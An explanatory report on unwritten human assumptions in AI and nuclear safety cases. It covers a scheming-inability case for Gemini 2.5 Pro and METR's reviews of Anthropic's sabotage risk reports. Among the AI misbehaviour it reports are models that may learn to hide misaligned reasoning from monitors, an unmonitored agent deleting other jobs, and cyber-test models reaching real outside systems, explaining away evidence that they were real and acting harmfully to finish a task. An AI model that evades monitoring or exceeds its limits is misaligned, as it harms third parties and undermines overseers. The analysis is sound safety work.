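# Unwritten assumptions in safety cases for deployed AI systems

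## Safety cases, credited measures and four kinds of unwritten assumption

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have written safety cases for decades, and AI researchers and developers have taken up the method since 2024. Many of these arguments depend on what people do once the system is running. For example, an argument may depend on a supervisor noticing a reading that looks wrong, or on a team always telephoning the control room before it opens a valve. If no document tells these people to do so, the argument rests on an unwritten assumption, which is a condition that the argument depends on but that is missing from the safety case or from the instructions of the people who must meet it.

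### What goes into a safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Until then, a company showed that its plant was safe by showing that it complied with fixed rules. Under the new approach, the regulator set a goal and the company chose how to argue that it had met it. Other British industries followed after disasters: the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

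Because each company chooses its own safety measures, a regulator learns what the company relies on mainly by reading the safety case, and can't easily see anything the document leaves out. Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how easily preparing a safety case turns into paperwork.

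*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's sketch for a general-purpose AI system, the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more must stay below one in ten million. The arguments are claims that together imply the system meets the objectives. The evidence includes test results and expert reviews. The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds, including assumptions about how people will use the system and how well its safeguards work. A statement about human behaviour can therefore enter a safety case as a condition, which does not have to be proved in the way a claim does.

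A safety case should also be kept current for as long as the system exists. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the recent work on AI for relying mainly on tests at release, whereas engineers in older industries update the case from the first design to decommissioning. This matters for human habits because staff work out their own ways of handling a system after they begin using it, when the release tests are over.

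### An invented hospital

In an invented example, a hospital buys an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and which medicines the patient now takes. The tool drafts 10,000 summaries a month, and 200 of them (2%) contain a harmful error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy. A hospital doctor reads each draft and signs it. In its safety case, the hospital states that doctors catch 95% of the harmful errors, which would leave ten a month to reach patients. The doctors have no written instructions for checking a draft.

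The company that built the tool is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor at the screen is the operator. The claim at the top of the safety case is that the tool is acceptably safe for drafting discharge summaries on this hospital's wards. Beneath it stand three supporting claims:

- At most 2% of drafts contain a harmful error. The evidence is a trial in which clinicians compared drafts with patient records.
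- No summary leaves the hospital without a doctor's signature. The evidence is a test of the software lock that holds back unsigned letters.
- Doctors catch 95% of the harmful errors before they sign.

If all three hold, few enough harmful errors reach patients. The first two are supported, but it is less obvious what should support the third, and the two notations that safety engineers commonly use handle it differently.

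### How the notations mark an assumption

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British community of safety engineers. A rectangle, called a goal, contains a claim. A parallelogram, called a strategy, describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the goals beneath it, and a circle refers to a piece of evidence. Solid-headed arrows show that one element supports another, and hollow-headed arrows attach background. No goal may support itself, directly or indirectly.

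An assumption goes into an oval with the letter A beside it. SCSC defines it as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", which the author asserts without support. A hollow diamond at the foot of a goal means instead that the author has left that line of argument undeveloped. In the standard's example, an engineer argues that a system is safe because the design eliminates every hazard, and attaches the assumption that the team has identified all credible hazards. If the team missed one, the conclusion fails however good the evidence on the others is.

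An assumption in GSN applies to the whole argument below the element it is attached to, so the author need not repeat it further down. This keeps the diagram readable, but an engineer who maintains one branch, such as the software lock in the hospital, can work for years without seeing the oval near the top labelled "Doctors catch 95% of harmful errors".

The other notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which the British safety consultancy Adelard developed. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lists only those three elements, and arguments are optional. CAE has no separate symbol for an assumption. Adelard's sample claims include "Training materials have been reviewed" and "Design personnel are suitably qualified", so statements about people are ordinary claims, which an author is expected to support with sub-claims, arguments or evidence. In plain CAE, the hospital's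 95% would be a claim, and a reviewer would see that it had no support beneath it.

A newer form of the notation removes this difference. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lets a safety case's author mark a claim as an assumption. It counts an argument as complete once every branch ends in evidence, an assumption, a reference to another completed case, or a residual risk, meaning a doubt that the author has examined and accepted. The Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards body, maintains a common data format for safety arguments in which a claim can be labelled "assumed" if it has no supporting evidence or argument, or "needsSupport" if it still requires some.

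These devices are useful for recording assumptions that authors know they are making. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, for instance, recommends an assumption as one way to record that system A is safe only while system B is in a certain configuration. But a GSN assumption consists of a symbol, an identifier and a sentence. It has no field for the person who must make the sentence true, or for the document containing that instruction. A hospital could record the 95% assumption in a complete and correct diagram without telling any doctor about it.

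### What it means to credit a measure

To credit a measure, which may be a device, a rule or a human action, is to rely on it when arguing that the risk is low enough. One can test for this by removing the measure from the safety case and checking whether the top claim still holds. Without the doctors' check, all 200 harmful drafts could go out each month, so the hospital credits the check. The patient or the family doctor who receives the letter may also notice an odd dose. These safeguards surely prevent some harm, but the hospital doesn't credit them, because its argument would hold without them.

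Safety engineers in several industries make this distinction in different terms. SLAC, a particle accelerator laboratory in California, generally requires "credited controls" to bring an initially unacceptable risk down to an acceptable level. It uses further "defense-in-depth" controls to reduce risks that are already acceptable. In the chemical industry, a common method called layers of protection analysis allows credit only for an independent protection layer. According to Primatech, a process safety consultancy, such a layer must at least be effective, independent and auditable, and the same safeguard may qualify for one accident scenario but not another. Primatech also says that mistakes about what qualifies are common.

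*Are your credits worthy*, a paper on hazard reviews in the chemical industry, describes one such mistake, in which review teams list a "mechanical integrity program" as a safeguard. A safeguard has to interrupt an accident once it has begun, whereas this kind of programme keeps equipment in working order. By the same reasoning, a hospital could not credit its annual course on good record-keeping as a safeguard against wrong doses. The course may keep doctors able to spot a wrong dose, but a doctor still has to spot it to stop it from reaching the patient.

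Crediting a measure in a safety analysis brings extra duties. At its nuclear sites, the US Department of Energy uses accident analysis to decide which controls need a formal safety designation (DOE, 2016). Most human actions fall under general safety management programmes, but DOE puts the important ones in a separate class, "specific administrative controls", and asks for more assurance that they will work. Missing one limit or requirement that the safety rules state specifically can be a violation by itself, whereas DOE treats a failure in a general programme as a violation only if it is serious enough to invalidate the assumptions of the safety analysis.

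DOE still prefers engineered controls to human ones because of the "inherent uncertainty of human performance". Despite this uncertainty, the US board that oversees safety at these sites found, according to DOE, that human controls frequently lacked the level of assurance that safety equipment received. The imbalance is more pressing for AI systems because designers who automate part of a task have usually treated human oversight as a central protection, as Habli and colleagues note of fields from clinical diagnosis to driving.

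### Four kinds of unwritten assumption

A credited human action can go unwritten in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

An unstated premise is a condition that the argument needs but its authors never mention, either because they took it for granted or because it did not occur to them. For example, many AI applications run on a model that an outside company maintains. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the company may change the model without notice, which undermines the assumption that the configuration stays frozen after approval. The hospital measured its 2% error rate on one version of the tool, so its argument needs somebody to learn of each update and repeat the measurement. If its authors did not think of updates, the safety case will not mention this requirement.

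Bloomfield and Rushby's technique exposes some unstated premises. They want the supporting claims, together with a "side-claim" that states when the step is valid, to entail the claim above by strict deduction, and they want the author to flag any step where this fails. Anyone who tries to deduce "harmful errors do not reach patients" from "a doctor reads every draft" will need to add that the doctor can see the patient's record. The technique is less help with premises about culture. Doctors who do not feel free to disagree with a machine oversee it poorly, but an author can write a deduction that looks complete without asking whether doctors on the wards in question feel free to disagree.

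A premise without a procedure appears in the safety case, but the people it describes have no instructions to follow. A reviewer who reads "Doctors catch 95% of harmful errors" can question the number and ask for evidence. The doctors do not normally read safety cases, so they may not know that anyone is relying on them to catch that many errors, and they check drafts as they see fit. Staff often fill the gap with an informal practice that they share and repeat but that no approved document describes. The practice may be good, but it can disappear when two or three people leave.

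A departure from procedure occurs when instructions exist but staff work differently. Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where nurses should always have a written prescription before they infuse a drug into a vein. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, the nurse may go ahead on a spoken order, on the understanding that the prescription will follow. Researchers found this by modelling how staff actually did the work, before anyone automated it. The departure lets patients receive urgent drugs in time, so it is not simply a lapse. An AI system that refused to proceed without an electronic prescription would enforce the written rule and remove an adjustment the ward relied on. The unwritten assumption here is the real practice, so a safety case that cites the procedure describes work that staff do not always do.

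The last kind is tacit skill, which a person can show in action but cannot fully put into words. For example, an experienced doctor may say that a dose within the normal range is wrong for a particular patient. She can give a reason or two, but hardly a rule that a new colleague could apply to the next draft. Tacit skill may also be missing from the safety case, and at least part of it will always be missing from the instructions. To distinguish it from the other kinds, one can ask whether somebody who watched the work closely could write down everything that matters. If so, the gap is one of documentation; otherwise, some tacit skill will stay unwritten however long the document grows.

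The table sorts the assumptions behind the invented hospital's safety case.

| What the hospital's argument needs | In the safety case? | In anyone's instructions? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors catch 95% of harmful errors | Yes | No | Premise without a procedure |
| The doctor who signs has treated the patient or has the record open | No | No | Unstated premise |
| Someone repeats the 2% measurement after each model update | No | No | Unstated premise |
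| A pharmacist compares the medicines list with the drug chart and marks mistakes before the doctor signs | Yes, as part of the basis for the 95% | Yes, but on busy days the pharmacist does it after the patient has gone home | Departure from procedure |
| An experienced doctor senses that a normal dose is wrong for this patient | No | No, and nobody could write it out in full | Tacit skill |
| Doctors read the medicines list first and look twice at anything that surprises them | No | No; senior doctors pass it on by word of mouth | Borderline |

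The last row is hard to classify because it combines two habits. The first is the reading order, which anyone could print on a card. If the safety case included the reading order before that card existed, it would be a premise without a procedure. The second habit is looking twice at anything surprising. That instruction would fit on the card too, but it protects patients only if the doctor is surprised by the right things, which takes tacit skill. A hospital that treats both habits as undocumented routine will write a page of guidance and consider the matter closed, while one that recognizes the skill will also want a way to find out which doctors have it.

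### The question

Must a credited measure be written down, and if so where, by whom and in what detail? One strict answer is the written-procedure standard, under which a human action may be credited only if a current, approved document sets out what the people concerned must do. Under that standard, the hospital could not count on its doctors to catch 95% of the errors until it had issued such a document, even if a trial had shown that they do.

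The hospital example shows why the smaller questions matter as much as the large one. The developer knows which mistakes the tool tends to make, but the hospital runs the wards and may never have seen the developer's test results. If the developer writes the instruction, it may not suit any particular ward. If each ward writes its own, the people who wrote the safety case may not know what the instruction contains. Where a sentence appears also determines who reads it, since the safety case goes to reviewers and ward procedures go to doctors.

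The level of detail is the most awkward part. Suppose the hospital adds the line "Please check this draft before signing" to the screen. Every doctor would then have an approved instruction but no explanation of how to check the draft. The US safety board recommended much more for human controls at nuclear sites. According to DOE's summary, the recommendation covers design features that make the control effective, specific operating limits, training and qualifications for the staff involved, and periodic checks that the control still works. Only some of this involves writing instructions, so a hospital could meet the written-procedure standard with a two-page checklist and still leave most of it undone.

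## Unwritten assumptions found in AI developers' safety cases

The hospital example is invented, but outside reviewers have found similar gaps in the arguments that AI developers publish about real systems. Incidents have exposed other gaps that no reviewer had noticed. The clearest examples come from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, partly because both companies have published arguments detailed enough to criticise, and Anthropic has also publicly described its own failures. The examples are therefore a poor guide to which developers are most careful.

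### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. In their view, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is running in). They tested the model on tasks designed to stand in for these abilities and concluded that it fell short on at least one of them.

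*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby developed. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind explained what it meant by the top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers relied on what the company had published.

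They could not find a description of the system. A reader of the safety case can't tell whether "the model" means the language model alone or also the software around it, such as long-term memory, access to tools and filters on its output. This matters because tools can give a model abilities it lacked in a test, while filters can remove some. Phuong and colleagues presumably had a particular arrangement in mind when they ran their tests. Their argument assumes, without saying so, that staff will use the model in that arrangement or in one no more capable.

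The safety case applies to "internal deployment", a phrase the reviewers found just as vague. They could not tell which teams would use the model, for what work or under whose supervision. The phrase could cover all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who work on Search, Android, Chrome, Gmail and other products, or only a research group. Colleagues in a small group may habitually review one another's code closely. If the model then moves to a team without that habit, the safety argument becomes weaker because it relied on close review without stating so. Google DeepMind could fill much of this gap by naming the teams and the checks they carry out.

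The safety case includes the premise about human oversight but gives little support for it. Phuong and colleagues state that people under default oversight, meaning a company's ordinary supervision of its employees, cannot cause severe harm. They infer that a model under comparable supervision would need exceptional stealth to do so. They label the evidence "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples. They found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, and they regarded this as an intuitive analogy.

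They offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change passed through the ordinary controls without any need for stealth.

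The second example is weaker than it looks because Knight Capital's loss was well below $1 billion, the threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm because the safety case does not define severe harm. The CrowdStrike update is enough to refute the premise as Phuong and colleagues worded it, since the premise covers everyone under default oversight, including careless employees. They could reply that both events were accidents and that they were writing about deliberate sabotage, but a model attempting sabotage could try to make a damaging change look like a careless one.

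Default oversight consists of things people do, such as reviewing a change before it goes live. Google surely has written rules for some of this, but the safety case does not connect the premise to any of them, so an employee who follows or rewrites those rules would not learn that the argument depends on them. The premise therefore belongs with those that have no procedure. The reviewers also doubted that supervision designed for employees would carry over to AI systems, which work faster, may all make the same mistake at once, and can produce more output than anyone has time to read.

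It is also unclear how long the safety case stays valid. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for dangerous abilities, and if a model stays below one, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will too. The argument relies partly on models lacking situational awareness, but the company is working to increase that ability because it makes products more useful. The reviewers asked for a statement of what behaviour would make the safety case invalid. Without one, the argument depends on the unstated assumption that somebody will notice when it no longer holds.

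Barrett and colleagues concluded that the safety case had important gaps and that the tests gave only weak support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the relevant abilities in real use. They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as research. The review therefore changed no publicly known decision. Its main text includes no reply from the company, and the reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the field.

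### METR's assurance checklist

An outside reviewer with access to unpublished material can ask the developer about an assumption instead of inferring it. METR, a California research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had such access when it reviewed Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued in the report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic calls the document a risk report, but a commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described it as "something like a safety case", and it has the claims, evidence and scope of one.

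METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an assurance checklist, similar to one that METR had earlier used with OpenAI for GPT-5. It worked as follows:

1. METR wrote down ten assumptions on which it expected its own assessment to depend.
2. Anthropic stated, for each one, whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explained its answer. METR asked the company to let employees see the answers, so that they could check what their employer had said.
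3. METR asked to interview employees who had not yet seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately.
4. METR compared what an employee believed with what the company had confirmed. It had interviewed one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.
5. METR asked for more detail where an answer, or a statement in the draft report, seemed important. It did so in five areas.

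Several of the assumptions concern the model's written reasoning. Claude models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's staff and monitoring software check it for signs of bad intentions. This works only if the model has no incentive to hide those signs. A developer can accidentally create that incentive by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, because the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not trained the model directly on whether people approved of its reasoning.

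Anthropic at first indicated that training pressure on the written reasoning had been negligible. After METR asked how much there had been, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of its report. It later published information about how it had dealt with such pressures in Opus 4 and two newer models.

Writing the assumption down did not expose the problem, because Anthropic had considered it and given a reassuring answer. The error came to light when METR asked for the details behind that answer. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead. The assumption is closest to an unstated premise that METR made explicit, but METR does not quote the draft, so it is unclear how much the draft already mentioned.

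The correction weakened the argument. METR noted as a significant issue that Opus 4 could have learned to keep simple misaligned reasoning out of its written text, particularly under training pressure, and this slightly reduced METR's confidence. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

METR found another gap in the report's account of how sabotage might happen. Anthropic rated how complicated it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison a later model's training data, but did not explain how it arrived at the ratings. According to METR, the difficulty probably depends on the precautions Anthropic's staff take, and without any precautions current models might be capable of sabotage. These precautions are an unstated assumption behind the ratings. METR again accepted the conclusion.

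An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Anthropic addressed many points by revising its report or answering questions, so some findings changed the argument before publication. Outsiders can't judge how well the checklist worked, because METR was unable to publish Anthropic's answers. A single interview is also a weak check on ten assumptions.

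Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case of training pressure on written reasoning. A fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally trained on a model's reasoning, which the company tries hard to avoid. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations and, in April, froze changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

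### Staff surveys and informal monitoring

By 2026, Anthropic's models could pass most of the tests the company had used to show that they were not too capable, so it turned to its employees' judgment instead. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether modest extra tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed so, and it based its assessment of the model's abilities mainly on this result.

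METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that the employees had not been unanimous at first. Three had answered that it was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that following up only with people who gave alarming answers might make them feel pressure to change those answers.

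METR returned to the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), after Anthropic had shared the questions. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. Anthropic also told METR that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR (2026) listed the miscounting of this missing reply as a significant issue in the summary it published with the review, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

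METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Its deeper objection was that people are bad at this kind of judgement. Its randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what programmers believe about the effect on their own work.

Of the four kinds, tacit skill fits the survey best. An employee who works with a model every day may have a sense of its limits that no test captures and that she can't fully explain. But nobody had measured whether these 16 employees had that skill, or how much time each had spent with the model. More detailed questions would show what the employees believe, but not whether they are right.

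This finding came closer to reversing a conclusion than any other in METR's reviews. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating if it had only the report to rely on. It agreed because its own tests had found limits to the model's abilities, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that the model had automated a whole field of research. Evidence from public use becomes available only after release, so it could not have supported a decision to release the model.

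Anthropic also assumed that employees would notice problems. It argued that a misaligned model would struggle to spread its aims to other copies of itself, because the channels between them carry plain text that software monitors automatically or that employees monitor "informally". The word "informally" suggests that no set procedure ensures employees will notice a problem. METR agreed that somebody inside the company would probably come across an odd message if it reached hundreds of copies within a few days, but objected that a message can look harmless to a person and still affect a model. It also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring software's coverage from about 10% of activity in the coding tool Claude Code to nearly all of it.

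A later incident illustrates the risk of leaving much of the work unmonitored. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of that name, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Monitoring covered neither the agent nor the helper agents it started. One of them deleted many jobs, and people found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that block such actions.

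Anthropic's 2025 report stated the assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. If one did, a misaligned Claude might find more opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic, since the other company's safeguards could be weaker. The February 2026 report still needed this assumption but left it out of its list of the claims it depended on, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. Partly because of this omission, METR only "mostly" agreed that the low rating would extend to other models.

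METR also advised Anthropic to test its review processes, including its scan of training environments, by deliberately trying to defeat them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had dismissed some of the scan's warnings as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Stricter criteria address an inadequate procedure, but they may help less than Anthropic hopes if the reviewers' difficulty was one of judgement.

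METR's independence in these reviews was limited. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, but did not. Participants in METR's later pilot across several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had no right to approve the main publication, but METR cautioned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### Biological filters that did not run for eleven months

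Reviewers can question only the parts of an argument they examine. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and those sections turned out to have a serious gap. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that should block its more capable models from helping to make biological weapons, had not been running everywhere.

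The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes extensively from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon filters did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so staff had no record that would have alerted them. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less demanding class of attacker it plans for.

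Anthropic's February report counted the filters as a safeguard while the gap was still open. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The argument depended on the unstated premise that the filters were running wherever people could converse freely with the models, and Anthropic had not thought of one such place. Somebody also departed from procedure by applying an internal setting to people outside the company, but fixing that setting would not have corrected the argument.

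Anthropic then looked for harm by having a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others came from exercises in which testers deliberately asked for harmful material. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. That conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations, because people read fewer than a hundred out of many millions.

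Despite the reassuring search, Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk that its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. No other finding here led a developer to correct a published rating. Anthropic made the correction itself, and The Next Web notes that the trust that can demand an outside review of these reports had not asked for one.

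### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Anthropic made a similar mistake about its test environments. In its cybersecurity tests, a model tries to break into the computers of a made-up company inside a closed environment. Anthropic runs these tests without many of its usual safeguards to measure what the model can do. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) states that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic therefore relied on isolation from the internet to keep the tests safe.

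On 23 July 2026, after OpenAI had reported that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic began to search the records of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

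The instructions for each test told the model that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment, and neither company knew. The assumption was written down, but in instructions to the model, which had no way to make it true. Anthropic's account mentions no instruction requiring an engineer at either company to check the connection before a run, though it lists such a check, live monitoring and a closer reading of the records among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The two companies could each have assumed that the other had dealt with it.

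The false statement may also have made matters worse. In most of the runs, the model assumed the real systems it encountered were part of the exercise, as the instructions implied. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as people intend. A month later, it kept the operational explanation but also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

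The company also acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that configuration before each evaluation, and to have a monitor that alerts a person and stops the run if the model goes beyond its limits. Anthropic has also changed the wording of the tests because it wants the model to read "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim that it has no access. The new instruction still applies if the connection is open by mistake.

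These events probably influenced a rating, though less directly than the filter gap did. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. The Next Web reports that the company attributed this to recent disclosures about how models behave in cybersecurity tests, and that it said its own arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the estimate to reflect uncertainty.

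The scope of the search of past tests is still in dispute. After Anthropic replied in August to questions from US congressman Greg Casar, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) sent a follow-up letter asking the company to specify which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered. The office also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it had reported were the only ones.

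## How nuclear regulators treat credited operator actions

The AI developers in these examples mostly decided for themselves which human actions to rely on and how much evidence they needed. Companies that run nuclear plants in the United States have less freedom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses commercial reactors, requires written instructions for work that affects safety, and companies need its approval before making certain changes to a plant. These two rules together come close to the written-procedure standard. The NRC also wants evidence that operators can carry out the instructions.

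### Written instructions and prior approval

Criterion V of Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations requires companies to set out "activities affecting quality" in documented instructions, procedures or drawings, and staff must follow them. The documents must be "of a type appropriate to the circumstances" and include criteria for judging whether the work succeeded. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide known as NUREG-1852, gives examples of activities that should each have their own written procedure, including bringing a reactor from shutdown to standby, fighting a fire and responding to safety-related alarms. Criterion V leaves the level of detail to judgement, so a short checklist may be enough for one task while another needs a long procedure.

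Whether a company may rely on an operator in the first place is a separate matter, which often falls under section 50.59 of the same regulations. Every plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes its safety systems and how they would cope with the accidents its designers planned for. Most of these systems start automatically, and when the NRC first licensed the plants, it accepted operator actions instead in only a few cases. Section 50.59 lets a company change what the report describes without asking the NRC, as long as the change passes a test. In 1997, a company had to ask first if the change raised an "unreviewed safety question", which it did if it might:

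- increase the probability or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the report had already analysed;
- make possible an accident or malfunction of a different type; or
- reduce a margin of safety on which the plant's operating limits were based.

A company could still get approval for such a change, but it had to wait for the NRC's review.

The NRC has since dropped the phrase "unreviewed safety question", and the test now allows minimal increases in risk. Many changes to operator actions still need NRC approval, according to its 2004 *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764). In May 2025, the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale by November 2026, so both rules may be reworded.

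### Prairie Island's cooling water

In October 1997, the NRC warned plant owners in *Information Notice No. 97-78* that more of them were relying on operators in place of automatic systems, or changing how fast operators had to act, often without enough thought about how people perform.

The Prairie Island plant in Minnesota takes its cooling water from the Mississippi. Its safety analysis report assumed that after an earthquake, an emergency intake pipe would deliver at least 18,000 gallons a minute without help from operators, even with the ordinary intake canal blocked and the river at its lowest. In November 1995, the owner, Northern States Power, tested the pipe and found that it delivered about 17,500 gallons a minute at normal river levels and would deliver 11,600 at low levels.

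The company made up the shortfall by changing its safety analysis so that operators would shut off nonessential equipment that used cooling water. To give them time, the company assumed that the ordinary canal would stay usable for at least an hour after the earthquake, although the canal was not qualified to withstand one. It also assumed that the river would not fall to its low level within that hour. It concluded that none of this needed the NRC's approval.

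The NRC disagreed because operators might fail to act or do the wrong thing, and nobody had analysed what would happen then. Its enforcement letter, *EA-96-402* (1997), proposed a fine of $50,000, the standard amount for a violation of that severity. The NRC refused to give the company credit for its corrective actions because it had tried to tell the company in April 1996 of its concern that the gates between the two intake structures might not stay open in an earthquake, and the company had not dealt with it.

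The company violated the rules by relying on the operators and the canal without prior approval. The NRC did not accuse it of lacking a written procedure, so the case is weak evidence for the written-procedure standard. But it shows that a company could break the rules by adding an unapproved human action to its argument, even if no one had failed to carry it out.

The NRC later let the plant operate on an interim basis under three licence conditions, until the company had an earthquake-proof water source that would give operators more time. According to the NRC's *Environmental Assessment*, the interim measures included a dedicated operator to identify an earthquake so that the plant could shed the nonessential loads. An argument could easily omit this step, because an author who writes "after an earthquake, operators will isolate the loads" may not ask how the operators will know that an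 earthquake has happened.

### Salem's eleven minutes

At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the company did have a written procedure. If a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water, emergency pumps first draw on a storage tank. When the tank runs low, the pumps must switch to water collected in a sump beneath the reactor. In 1989, the NRC approved a semi-automatic method for this switch, in which some valves move by themselves and operators carry out more than ten actions by hand. Water was supposed to keep reaching the reactor core throughout the switch.

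In 1995 and 1996, the company found that operators might not always finish the switch before the tank reached a second, lower alarm, when their procedures required them to stop every emergency pump still drawing from the tank. The company changed its emergency procedures and accepted an interruption in emergency cooling. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-60* (1997) explains that, for a small pipe break, the company calculated that the tank would reach the second alarm after 10 minutes but allowed operators 11.8 minutes to complete the switch, which left 1.8 minutes without cooling flow. For another kind of break, the interruption lasted five minutes. In its October notice, the NRC put the allowance for a small break at 11.3 minutes. The company had calculated that the core would stay under water during these interruptions, and it made the change without asking the NRC.

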